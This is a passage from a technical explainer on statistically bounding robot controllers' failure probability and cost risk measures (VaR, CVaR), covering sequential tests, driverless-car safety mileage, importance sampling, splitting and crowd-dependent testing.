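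In symbols, k is the smallest index for which Bin(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ. With 200 crossings and τ = 0.9, about 180 should cost less than the VaR. The chance that at least 187 do is 5.7%, which is above the 5% allowed for 95% confidence, and the chance that at least 188 do is 3.2%. The bound is therefore the 188th lowest cost, which is the 36 s taken by the 13th slowest crossing. The tester can state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of crossings take no more than 36 s. This statement would still hold if each of the four failures had been assigned a cost of a million seconds.

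The test needs at least ln δ / ln τ rollouts, which is 29 for τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. With fewer, even the slowest observed crossing has more than a 5% chance of being below the true VaR.

Scheffé and Tukey described this bound in 1945, but robotics papers have often used looser ones based on the DKW inequality. For the hall robot, the DKW bound would be the sample quantile at level 0.9 + 0.087, which is the 198th lowest cost. That cost belongs to a failed run, so the bound would be 60 s, which is uninformative. The DKW bound is looser because it covers all cost levels at once, which isn't necessary for a single VaR.

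### A VaR limit is a limit on the success probability

A VaR requirement can always be rewritten as a requirement on the probability of success:

VaR_τ(J) ≤ c exactly when Pr[J ≤ c] ≥ τ

Requiring the hall robot's VaR at τ = 0.95 to be at most 40 s is the same as requiring at least 95% of crossings to take at most 40 s. Control engineers call the second requirement a chance constraint.

Testing the VaR bound against a cost limit also gives the same result as testing the failure probability. For τ = 0.95 and 200 crossings, the VaR bound is the 196th lowest cost, which is 36 s. This is below the 40 s limit, so the robot passes. If the tester instead counts every crossing over 40 s as a failure, there are four failures, and the Clopper–Pearson bound of 4.5% is below the 5% allowed, so the robot passes again. Vincent and colleagues note that applying the VaR bound to costs of 0 and 1 reproduces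 the Clopper–Pearson bound.

To count failures, the tester must choose the 40 s limit before seeing the data. With the VaR bound, the tester instead fixes the fraction τ beforehand and reads the crossing time off the results.

### Conditional value-at-risk

VaR doesn't depend on how bad the worst runs are. Two robots can have the same VaR of 36 s even if the slowest tenth of one robot's crossings take 40 s and the other's take an hour. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over that worst fraction. Formally, it averages the VaR over all levels from τ to 1:

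CVaR_τ(J) = (1 / (1 − τ)) ∫ VaR_γ(J) dγ, with γ running from τ to 1

At τ = 0, CVaR equals the mean. CVaR is never lower than the mean or the VaR at the same τ. In the hall test, the slowest tenth of runs contains 4 failures at 60 s and 16 crossings at 36 s, so the observed CVaR at τ = 0.9 is the mean of those 20 times, 40.8 s.

CVaR depends on the tail, so its bound needs a maximum. The derivation is the same as for the mean, except that the tester averages only the worst 1 − τ of the lowered distribution. Let k be the smallest index for which k/n − η − τ ≥ 0. Then

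upper bound on CVaR_τ = [η J_ub + (k/n − η − τ) J₍ₖ₎ + (J₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎)/n] / (1 − τ)

Thomas and Learned-Miller published an equivalent bound in 2019. The formula requires η ≤ 1 − τ, because otherwise the share moved to the maximum would fill the entire tail. The number of rollouts n must therefore be at least ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − τ)²), which is 150 for the worst tenth at 95% confidence.

Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a useful bound. The worst tenth of the hall test's 200 crossings contains 20 crossings. The DKW gap η moves the equivalent of 17.3 of these to 60 s, and the remaining 2.7 are failures, which already count as 60 s. The upper bound on the CVaR is therefore 60 s, no better than the bound the tester had before the test. With 2,000 crossings and the same proportions of slow and failed runs, η would fall to 0.027 and the bound to 47.4 s.

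### How tight the bounds were in simulation

Vincent and colleagues checked the three cost measures in the same way as the failure probability, with 1,000 bounds, each computed from 100 fresh rollouts, and δ = 0.2. They tested VaR on a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah, the mean on the Ant, and CVaR on a robot called Swimmer, with τ = 0.7 for VaR and CVaR. Each cost was the negative of MuJoCo's standard reward, which favours moving forward with little effort.

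The cost bounds also held in at least 80% of the repetitions. The VaR bound was quite tight, like the failure-probability bound, but the bounds on the mean and CVaR were looser. With n = 100 and δ = 0.2, η is about 0.09, so the formulas move about nine rollouts in every hundred to the maximum. These nine affect CVaR more than the mean because its tail contains only thirty rollouts.

The experiment also needed clipping because the Ant's total cost over 20 steps had to lie between −40 and 0. Each clipped rollout counted as 0, the worst allowed cost. Compared with bounds from earlier papers, Vincent and colleagues' bounds were the least conservative for all three cost measures, but their later experiments used only VaR and the failure probability.

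### Several measures from one test

A deployer may want bounds on the mean, the VaR and the failure probability from the same 200 crossings. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. The tester can divide δ among the three bounds or run a separate test for each.

Another way is to use the DKW inequality, which covers the entire distribution at once. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a single DKW band to bound the mean, any number of quantiles (also called VaR levels), CVaR and other risk measures. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ does not need to be divided among them.

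One example is a model of coupon collecting with 17 billion states. 1,000 simulations gave a lower bound of 11.82 on the mean number of draws, but no upper bound, because the number of draws has no maximum. The 30% quantile was between 10 and 11. The CVaR, which was between 7.28 and 9.21, is the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes here, since low values are the bad ones for a reward. It has a finite upper bound because it leaves out the highest outcomes. For a cost, the highest outcomes are the bad ones, so bounding the CVaR from above would still require a maximum cost.

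With only a few measures, dividing δ among them often works better than the DKW band. Suppose the hall tester wants four bounds and gives each an error rate of 1.25%. The VaR bound at τ = 0.9 then moves from the 13th to the 11th slowest crossing, which also took 36 s, while the DKW band gives 60 s. The band makes more sense when the tester wants many levels or hasn't decided which ones matter.

### Safety margins and temporal logic

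A cost can also record how narrowly a run met a safety requirement. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives each run a robustness value, which is how much the trajectory would have to change to break the requirement. The value is negative if the run broke it. If the hall robot must stay at least 0.5 m from every pedestrian, a run whose closest approach is 0.8 m has a robustness of 0.3 m.

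Requirements can also involve timing. Engineers write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "within ten seconds". In one of Cleaveland and colleagues' test cases, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline may leave the best range of distances for its sonar but must return to it within a set time. A standard calculation gives each run a single robustness value, however complicated the requirement.

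The cost is the negative of the robustness, so the VaR and CVaR bounds apply unchanged. If the VaR bound at τ = 0.9 is −0.2 m, at least 90% of runs meet the requirement by 0.2 m or more. The CVaR bound still requires a maximum cost, which the tester can set by clipping.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared six neural-network controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through a corridor using 21 laser distance readings. They simulated 50,000 runs of each controller. When the readings were noisy but otherwise accurate, every VaR bound at τ = 0.9 was negative, so each controller kept its required distance from the walls in at least 90% of runs. When five of the readings failed in each run, all six bounds were positive, so the data no longer supported that claim.

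VaR and CVaR also ranked the controllers differently in the runs with failed readings. Controller 4 had the lowest VaR, at 0.026 compared with 0.030 for controller 6. But its CVaR was higher than controller 6's, at 0.106 compared with 0.078, because its worst runs broke the requirement by more.

Their VaR formula is looser than the binomial one. With 50,000 runs, it uses the cost at the 91.6% level of the sample, while the binomial method would use the 90.2% level. With the hall robot's 200 runs, their formula would need a level above 100%, so it would give no bound.

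The table lists the minimum number of samples for 95% confidence, with τ = 0.9 for VaR and CVaR. Useful bounds on the mean and CVaR usually require many more.

| Measure | What it tells the deployer | Assumption beyond i.i.d. rollouts | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability q | How often a run fails | None | 29 without a failure, to show q ≤ 10% |
| Expected cost (DKW) | The average cost of a run | Known maximum or clipping | ln(1/δ) / 2, or 2 |
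| VaR | The cost that 90% of runs do not exceed | None | ln δ / ln τ, or 29 |
| CVaR | The average cost of the worst tenth of runs | Known maximum or clipping | ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − τ)²), or 150 |
| VaR of negative robustness | The safety margin that 90% of runs keep | A requirement that gives each run a numerical margin | ln δ / ln τ, or 29 |

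## How many trials are needed, and what if failures are rare?

A test is shortest when the controller never fails in it. If the true failure probability is ε, the chance of n independent rollouts without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester needs enough rollouts to bring this chance down to δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Tolerated failure probability ε | Failure-free rollouts at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
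|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, n is close to 3/ε, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε when ε is small. A limit ten times stricter therefore takes about ten times as many rollouts, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. At 22 s per crossing, the hall robot would have to cross for more than 18 hours without failing to show with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.1%.

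### Estimating q takes more trials than bounding it

A clean record shows that q is below ε, but not how far below. Suppose the tester wants to know q to within a margin h on either side. Okamoto's bound, the version of Hoeffding's inequality for proportions, requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 rollouts. Showing that q is at most 1% at the same confidence takes 299 rollouts if none fail. The gap widens as h and ε shrink, because n grows with 1/h² here and only with 1/ε in the failure-free test. A margin of 0.1 points takes 1.84 million rollouts.

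The method accounts for many of these trials. Budde and colleagues report that a Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 trials for the same margin, with the maximum at a failure rate of 50%. They also describe a two-step approach for controllers that fail less often. The tester uses part of δ to get a rough interval for q, then plans the main test for the value in that interval that requires the most trials. For the hall robot, the first 200 crossings show with 99% confidence that q is below 6%. About 2,500 more crossings would then be enough, with the remaining 4% error probability.

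### Leaving room for a good controller to pass

Most good controllers fail occasionally, so the failure-free test rejects many of them. A robot with q = 2%, which is below the 5% limit, gets through 59 crossings without a failure only 30% of the time. The tester can allow some failures if the test is longer. Every test in this table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a robot with q above 5%.

| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Robot with q = 1% passes | Robot with q = 2% passes |
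|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 81% |
| 311 | 9 | over 99% | 90% |

The hall test used 200 crossings, 19 more than it needed for the four failures it allowed. The extra crossings raised the chance of rejecting a robot that fails 2% of the time from 30% to 37%, because they gave it more chances to fail a fifth time.

The required number of crossings rises steeply as the good controller gets closer to the limit. To pass a robot with q = 4% nine times out of ten, the tester would need about 3,700 crossings instead of 311. A developer may find it easier to improve the robot slightly than to prove that it is barely good enough.

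### Stopping when the result looks good

All these numbers assume that the tester fixes n in advance. Suppose the tester instead recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every crossing and stops as soon as it falls to 5%. The robot then passes if it has no failures in its first 59 crossings, or at most one in its first 93, or at most two in its first 124, and so on.

Each of these checks alone has an error rate of at most 5%, but the robot needs to pass only one of them. If its true failure probability is just over 5%, it has a 4.9% chance of passing at 59 crossings and about a 12% chance of passing at some point in the first 200. This chance increases the longer the tester is willing to continue.

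Budde and colleagues trace the problem to a correlation between the observed failure rate and the width of the interval. A lucky run of successes lowers the rate and narrows the interval, so the test tends to stop when the data are misleading.

The same thing happens when a researcher runs 20 trials, finds the result not quite significant, and adds 20 more. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard method for comparing two success rates after a fixed number of trials. When they applied the test repeatedly as results arrived, they found a difference between equally good controllers more often than the 5% false positive rate they had set.

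The simplest fix is to plan the checks in advance and divide δ among them. With five checks, each would use 99% confidence. A less conservative correction, which Budde and colleagues credit to Frey, uses a single confidence level for every check, chosen to keep the error probability of the whole series within δ. This level becomes very hard to calculate at a few hundred rollouts.

### Wald's sequential test

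Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every rollout without losing the statistical guarantee.

1. Choose a failure probability that is too high, here ε = 5%, and a lower one at which the robot should pass, here 2%.
2. Start with a score of 1.
3. After each crossing, multiply the score by the probability of that outcome at 2%, divided by its probability at 5%. A success multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032. A failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
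4. Accept the robot if the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20.
5. Reject it if the score falls to 0.1, the tolerated chance of rejecting a robot with q = 2%.
6. Otherwise, run another crossing.

If q is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1. Ville's inequality then applies to the score as it did to the gambler's money in the betting bounds, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If q is above 5%, the average multiplier is below 1 and the robot is even less likely to pass. Wald's own thresholds, 18 and about 0.105 in this example, are slightly easier to reach but control the two error rates only approximately.

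A robot that never fails passes after 97 crossings, and each failure cancels the effect of about 29 successes. If the hall robot had four failures in 200 crossings and neither threshold had stopped the test earlier, its score would be 11.3. The tester would have to continue, and the robot would pass after 19 more successes in a row.

The test takes an average of about 215 crossings when q is 2% and about 145 when q is 5%, compared with 311 for the fixed test that accepts a robot with a q of 2% nine times out of ten. A robot with q near 3.3% takes longest, about 280 crossings on average, because its score tends neither to rise nor to fall. A single test can run well beyond 311 crossings, so a tester with a limited budget needs a rule for stopping without accepting the robot, which is always safe for the deployer.

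Budde and colleagues call the range between the two chosen values an indifference region because either answer is acceptable there. The test is efficient because it settles only this one question and doesn't estimate how low q is.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … that are all correct together with the stated confidence:

Pr[q ≤ Uₙ for every n] ≥ 1 − δ

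A Clopper–Pearson bound is guaranteed only for a single number of rollouts n, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence remains valid no matter when the tester checks the results or why they stop, and they can add rollouts later.

Wald's score gives one such sequence. The tester keeps a score for each candidate value q′, multiplying it by 0.98/(1 − q′) after a success and by 0.02/q′ after a failure, and rules out q′ when its score reaches 20. The bound is the smallest value above which every candidate has been ruled out. After 200 crossings with four failures, it is 5.4%, compared with 4.5% for Clopper–Pearson. It is higher because it remains valid whenever the tester chooses to stop.

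The 2% in these multipliers is the tester's guess at the true failure probability. As long as the tester chooses it before seeing the data, a poor guess loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The betting bounds on expected cost are also confidence sequences.

### Comparing two controllers

Researchers often compare a new controller with an old one, which adds a second source of chance. They usually can't rely on published success rates for this. Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on robot hands state what counts as a success, but no two use the same criterion. Researchers therefore need to run both controllers under the same conditions, typically with 10 to 60 trials of each on real hardware.

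Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP for this problem. The tester first fixes δ, here the chance of declaring the new controller better when it isn't, and a maximum number of trials. After n trials of each controller, the test uses only the two success counts. For each n, a computer finds the largest set of count pairs at which the test can stop and declare the new controller better.

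The test must not declare one of two equally good controllers better too often, whatever success rate they share. STEP spreads the permitted error probability δ evenly over the planned trials, so with δ = 5% and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the permitted error. A computer works out the decision rule before the first trial, so during the experiment the tester only has to look up the current counts.

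| Task | Success rates compared | Trials recorded per controller | STEP decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill (hardware) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate (hardware) | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulation) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
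| Stacking a cube (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The towel test compared the same network at two stages of training, and the spill test compared one controller's performance on familiar objects with its performance on unfamiliar ones. The hardware tests used δ = 5% and the simulated ones used 1%. Setting a generous maximum added few trials. With a limit of 500 instead of 50, the towel comparison using STEP still ended in a decision after 23 trials per controller.

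One hundred trials can be too few to detect a small difference between controllers. On the carrot task, the success rates of OpenVLA and Octo, two openly available controllers that follow language instructions, differed by eight percentage points, and neither STEP nor the two other sequential tests could detect the difference.

Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per controller. Lai's test, which relies on a bell-curve approximation, needed 578, or 47% more, and an existing betting-style test needed 554. The ranking varied by task, and Lai's test needed slightly fewer trials than STEP on the eggplant task. Each stopping time comes from one recorded sequence of trials, so small differences mean little. STEP's advantage was clearest on the cube task, where both success rates were close to zero and the bell-curve approximation is poor.

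### Grading the trials

A success-or-failure record treats a robot that completes 90% of a task like one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore extend sequential comparison to any progress score between 0 and 1. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old controllers. As in the betting bounds, the test sets the stake ξ, here between 0 and 1, from earlier trials only. It declares the new controller better when the evidence reaches 1/δ.

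Their main theorem describes δ as a limit on the share of declared improvements that are wrong, but Ville's inequality limits only the chance of declaring an improvement when the new controller is no better.

The replayed trials came from an earlier study that compared controllers pretrained on many tasks with controllers trained on one. Each task had six to eight possible grades, based on the share of subtasks completed.

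| Data | Fixed test | STEP on success or failure | N-SCORE on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 rollouts | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 rollouts | 376 | 286 |

On a simulated task where the robot empties out vegetables, N-SCORE reached a decision after 38 trials per controller, while STEP needed 154. On one simulated task and one hardware task, no test reached a decision.

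Most of this reduction in trials comes from using graded data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, applied to the same data, needed 604 simulated and 260 hardware rollouts. N-SCORE's own advantage appears in harder comparisons, such as one between two reinforcement-learning methods balancing a simulated pendulum, where it needed 267 trials per controller and the betting method needed 677. STEP still needs fewer trials when the data record only success or failure. It averaged 95 trials in simulated comparisons, against 118 for the version of N-SCORE designed for such data.

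A graded comparison also measures something different from success probability. One controller may complete more subtasks on average but finish the whole job less often, for instance if it always fails at the last step. The tester needs to decide which measure matters before choosing the faster, graded test.

### Counting crashes on the road

On public roads, failures are so rare that even a failure-free test is very long. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They treated each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the failure-free formula gives

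n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other claims take longer, as this selection of their results shows.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
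| Failure rate known to within 20% of its value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row uses the formula

n = λ₁ (z₁ + z₂)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

Here λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the car's true rate, z₁ = 1.645 sets the confidence, and z₂ = 0.842 sets the chance of success. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a car that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate evidence may therefore arrive only after many of the cars are already in use.

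Ten years later, some of that evidence exists. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
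| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The evidence on serious crashes is strong even though there were few of them. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the human benchmark predicts, which implies about three instead of 58. An exact bound for counts per mile, the counterpart of Clopper–Pearson, puts Waymo's rate below 0.029 per million miles with 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate. The Kalra and Paddock mileages are much larger partly because they are for detecting a 20% improvement in a much rarer outcome.

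The total is also close to 275 million miles, but this doesn't establish how the death rates compare. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all US roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Even with a benchmark that matched Waymo's roads and vehicles, one death in the test would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

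Sampling error is now a smaller concern than the choice of comparison. In its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by motor insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% interval for the Waymo rate is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles.

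The two studies' results for individual cities differ much more. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports IIHS reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three, at 90%. The studies count different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its human injury rate for unreported crashes, and weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both analyses favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage in a given city depends heavily on these choices.

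Road mileage also doesn't fully fit the assumption of a fixed controller. Waymo assesses new software before each release, so its total mileage covers successive controllers. The average describes the fleet's record across these versions, and a bound on the newest version alone would have to use only the miles driven since its release.

### Importance sampling

Simulation is faster than driving, but estimating the probability of a rare event still takes many simulated trials. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the example of a near mid-air collision with a probability of one in a billion per encounter, which requires billions of simulated encounters. In general, estimating a small failure probability q with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/q plain rollouts.

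Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then corrects for it. If p(x) is the normal probability of scenario x and g(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, called the proposal, each rollout gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / g(x)

The estimate of q is the sum of the weights of the failed rollouts, divided by n. A scenario sampled 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500, so the estimate is right on average.

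Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a pillar in 0.1% of hall crossings, and the robot hits the pedestrian in 20% of those cases. If it never hits anyone otherwise, the collision probability is 0.02% per crossing. A plain test of 1,000 crossings would then have an 82% chance of producing no collisions.

If someone steps out in half of the 1,000 simulated crossings, each of those crossings has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of them end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, the correct value. Its standard error is about 9.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 crossings to reach the same standard error.

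Choosing the proposal is the hard part. One common approach, the cross-entropy method, runs a batch of scenarios, shifts the proposal towards those that failed or came closest to failing, and repeats. *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) describes similar ideas from traffic research, including libraries of critical test scenarios and simulated drivers that occasionally behave aggressively in otherwise natural traffic. Adaptive stress testing helps find the most likely failures but doesn't by itself give the total probability of failure.

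### When the proposal misses a way of failing

The example works because the tester knows how the robot fails. Suppose the robot also misreads a reflection on the floor and hits someone in one ordinary crossing out of 5,000. The true collision probability then doubles to about 0.04%.

The altered test includes only about 500 ordinary crossings, so it misses this fault about 90% of the time. The estimate then stays near 0.02%, and its small standard error makes it look reliable. In most of the remaining tests, one such collision with a weight of almost 2 pushes the estimate up to about 0.22%. The estimates average to the correct value over many tests, but almost all of them are far from it. If the proposal left out ordinary crossings, the estimate would be too low however long the test ran.

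If 500 ordinary crossings produce no collisions, the failure probability in those conditions could still be as high as about 0.6%. A valid upper bound on the robot's overall collision probability is therefore also about 0.6%, while 1,000 plain crossings without a collision would give 0.3%. Importance sampling greatly improved the estimate but loosened the guaranteed bound. It can tighten the bound only if the tester can rule out failures in ordinary crossings on other grounds, or tests enough of those crossings as well.

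For more complicated proposals, a rollout's weighted result also lies between 0 and the largest possible weight, so the bounds for expected cost apply with that weight as the maximum. Mixing a fixed share of normal scenarios into the proposal limits this maximum. If the share is one half, no weight can exceed 2.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests a certification method of this kind on adaptive cruise control. A following car has to brake to avoid the car ahead, and any collision within 10 s counts as a failure. The set of supposedly safe starting states comes from a simple model that assumes hard braking at 8 m/s². The test limits braking to 3 m/s², so some of these states lead to a crash. Plain sampling rarely picks them because they lie in a small region at the edge of the set.

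A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns where this region lies from a series of trial runs, and the proposal distribution concentrates samples there. The learned region still missed some failures. A reference run of 100 million plain simulations put the true failure probability at 0.845%. The importance-sampling result converged quickly to this value, while a binomial bound from plain sampling varied considerably.

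This is encouraging, but failures with a probability of 0.845% aren't very rare. A plain test of 1,000 runs would typically produce about eight failures and give an upper bound of about 1.4%. The experiment doesn't show that a learned region would be accurate enough when a collision happens once in ten million runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of rare failures without changing the scenario probabilities. It breaks a collision into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has been reached, such as coming within 2 m of a pedestrian, then 1 m, then 0.5 m, then touching. The collision probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before.

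The simulator starts 1,000 rollouts and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. It then restarts 1,000 copies from those saved states with fresh random noise, and repeats this at every stage. If one in ten reaches the next stage each time, the estimated probability of reaching the fourth stage is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, these 4,000 partial rollouts give a relative standard error of about 19%. Plain simulation would need about 278,000 rollouts for the same precision.

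*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) applies splitting to two automated cars on a road. One car changes lanes. The other learns of this only at close range, estimates the time to collision and decides whether to continue its own manoeuvre or turn back. Plain simulation produced no collisions and so estimated the collision probability as zero, while splitting estimated it to be on the order of 10⁻⁷. Because n collision-free runs are consistent with any probability up to about 3/n, plain simulation could not distinguish 10⁻⁷ from much larger values.

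Splitting normally gives an estimate with an approximate error, not a bound that holds for every sample size. The copies share a history, so they are not independent rollouts and Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply. Splitting also needs randomness after the restart. If only the start state is random, as in the locomotion tests of Vincent and colleagues, every copy repeats the original run.

Splitting can also miss failures, for example when it measures danger by the distance between the robot and a pedestrian. A pedestrian hidden behind a pillar may be 3 m from the robot until the last moment, while the saved states all come from slow approaches in open space. Continuing from those states steers the simulation away from the sudden collision.

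Importance sampling and splitting also both depend on how well the simulator models rare events, which ordinary data check least. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) argues that models fitted to everyday traffic reproduce common behaviour but drastically underestimate rare, dangerous situations. In one earlier attempt to predict realistic collision rates, researchers had to correct the simulator's raw collision counts by several orders of magnitude.

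## What changes when the obstacles move and react to the robot?

People in the hall slow down, step aside or stop to look at the robot, so a change to the controller also changes where they walk. A tester can certify the closed loop, treating the robot and the people around it as one system and counting failed crossings. An engineer can instead certify predictions of where people will walk and make the robot avoid the predicted areas.

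### Drawing new obstacle motion in every rollout

In a closed-loop test, the simulator draws new random features for each pedestrian in every crossing, such as the entrance, destination, walking speed and willingness to give way. The controller cannot influence these features, so they belong to the scenario. The path the pedestrian then walks depends on both the scenario and the robot.

If every crossing uses fresh draws and the same controller, the crossings are i.i.d., so the Clopper–Pearson bound holds however strongly the people and the robot affect each other. Four failures in 200 crossings give an upper bound of 4.5% on the failure probability, even if every pedestrian changed course because of the robot.

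The result depends on how the simulated people react. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) distinguishes two assumptions about moving obstacles: either they never hit a stopped robot, or they don't give way, so the robot has to reach a refuge outside the traffic before it can stop safely. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure could have a low collision rate under the first assumption and a high one under the second. Whether real people behave like the simulated ones is part of the wider problem of simulator error.

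### Replaying recorded pedestrians

When a simulator replays recordings of real pedestrians instead of simulating them, the pedestrians don't react to the robot. If the robot stops in a doorway, a recorded pedestrian may walk straight through the robot, and the simulator counts a collision where a real person would have walked around.

Replay can also make a robot look too safe. Suppose the recordings show people stepping aside for an older, slower robot as it crosses a hall. A faster robot tested against these recordings on the same route finds a clear path, even though some of those people might not have moved in time for it.

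More replays don't correct the error caused by recorded pedestrians not reacting to the robot. Suppose 10 of 200 replayed crossings end in a collision, but in 8 of them a recorded pedestrian walked into a stationary robot that a real person would have avoided. The upper bound on the collision rate is about 8%, but it would be about 3% if only the other 2 collisions had happened. With thousands of replays, the bound would settle near 5%, the collision rate for people who ignore the robot.

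In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) ran a car through a junction in the driving simulator CARLA with 100 pedestrian trajectories collected beforehand. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one run, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.7% on the probability of coming too close. This bound applies to pedestrians whose paths don't depend on the car. Replaying collected trajectories is accurate for obstacles that don't react, such as a trolley on a fixed track.

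### Separate bounds for quiet and crowded halls

The service robot that Malmir and colleagues trained failed about three times as often with ten pedestrians as with five. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPath*, compared four learned navigation methods in simulated buildings with 35 and 55 pedestrians. These are the results for the building called Freiburg:

| Method | Success with 35 pedestrians | Success with 55 pedestrians |
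|---|---|---|
| AutoPath | 93% | 88% |
| CrowdSurfer | 80% | 68% |
| DRL-VO | 78% | 72% |
| PathRL | 71% | 54% |

PathRL's success rate averages about 63% over the two crowd densities, but it fails in almost half of its runs in the denser crowd. The effect of density also depends on the building. In another building, AutoPath's success rate was 94% with 35 pedestrians and 95% with 55. Each rate comes from four trials over the same 25 waypoints, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

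To keep a good average from hiding failures in crowds, the tester can bound each density level separately:

1. Define the levels before seeing any results.
2. Count the people in the hall at the start of each crossing to assign it to a level. A count taken later could depend on the robot, which may drive people away.
3. Divide δ among the levels. With three levels and δ = 5%, each gets 1.67%.
4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each level from its own crossings.

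All three bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence. Suppose the hall test's 200 crossings and four failures were spread like this:

| People at the start | Crossings | Failures | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 120 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 60 | 1 | 9.7% |
| More than 10 | 20 | 3 | 40% |

The overall bound of 4.5% doesn't show how high the bound is for crowded crossings, in the last row. The bound for crowded crossings is high partly because the robot failed in 15% of them and partly because there were only 20. A better test would run a planned number of crossings at each level of crowding instead of leaving the mix to ordinary traffic.

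Dividing δ by three adds relatively few crossings. Showing that the failure probability at one level is at most 5% takes 80 failure-free crossings instead of 59. Testing each level separately adds more, because every level needs its own 80.

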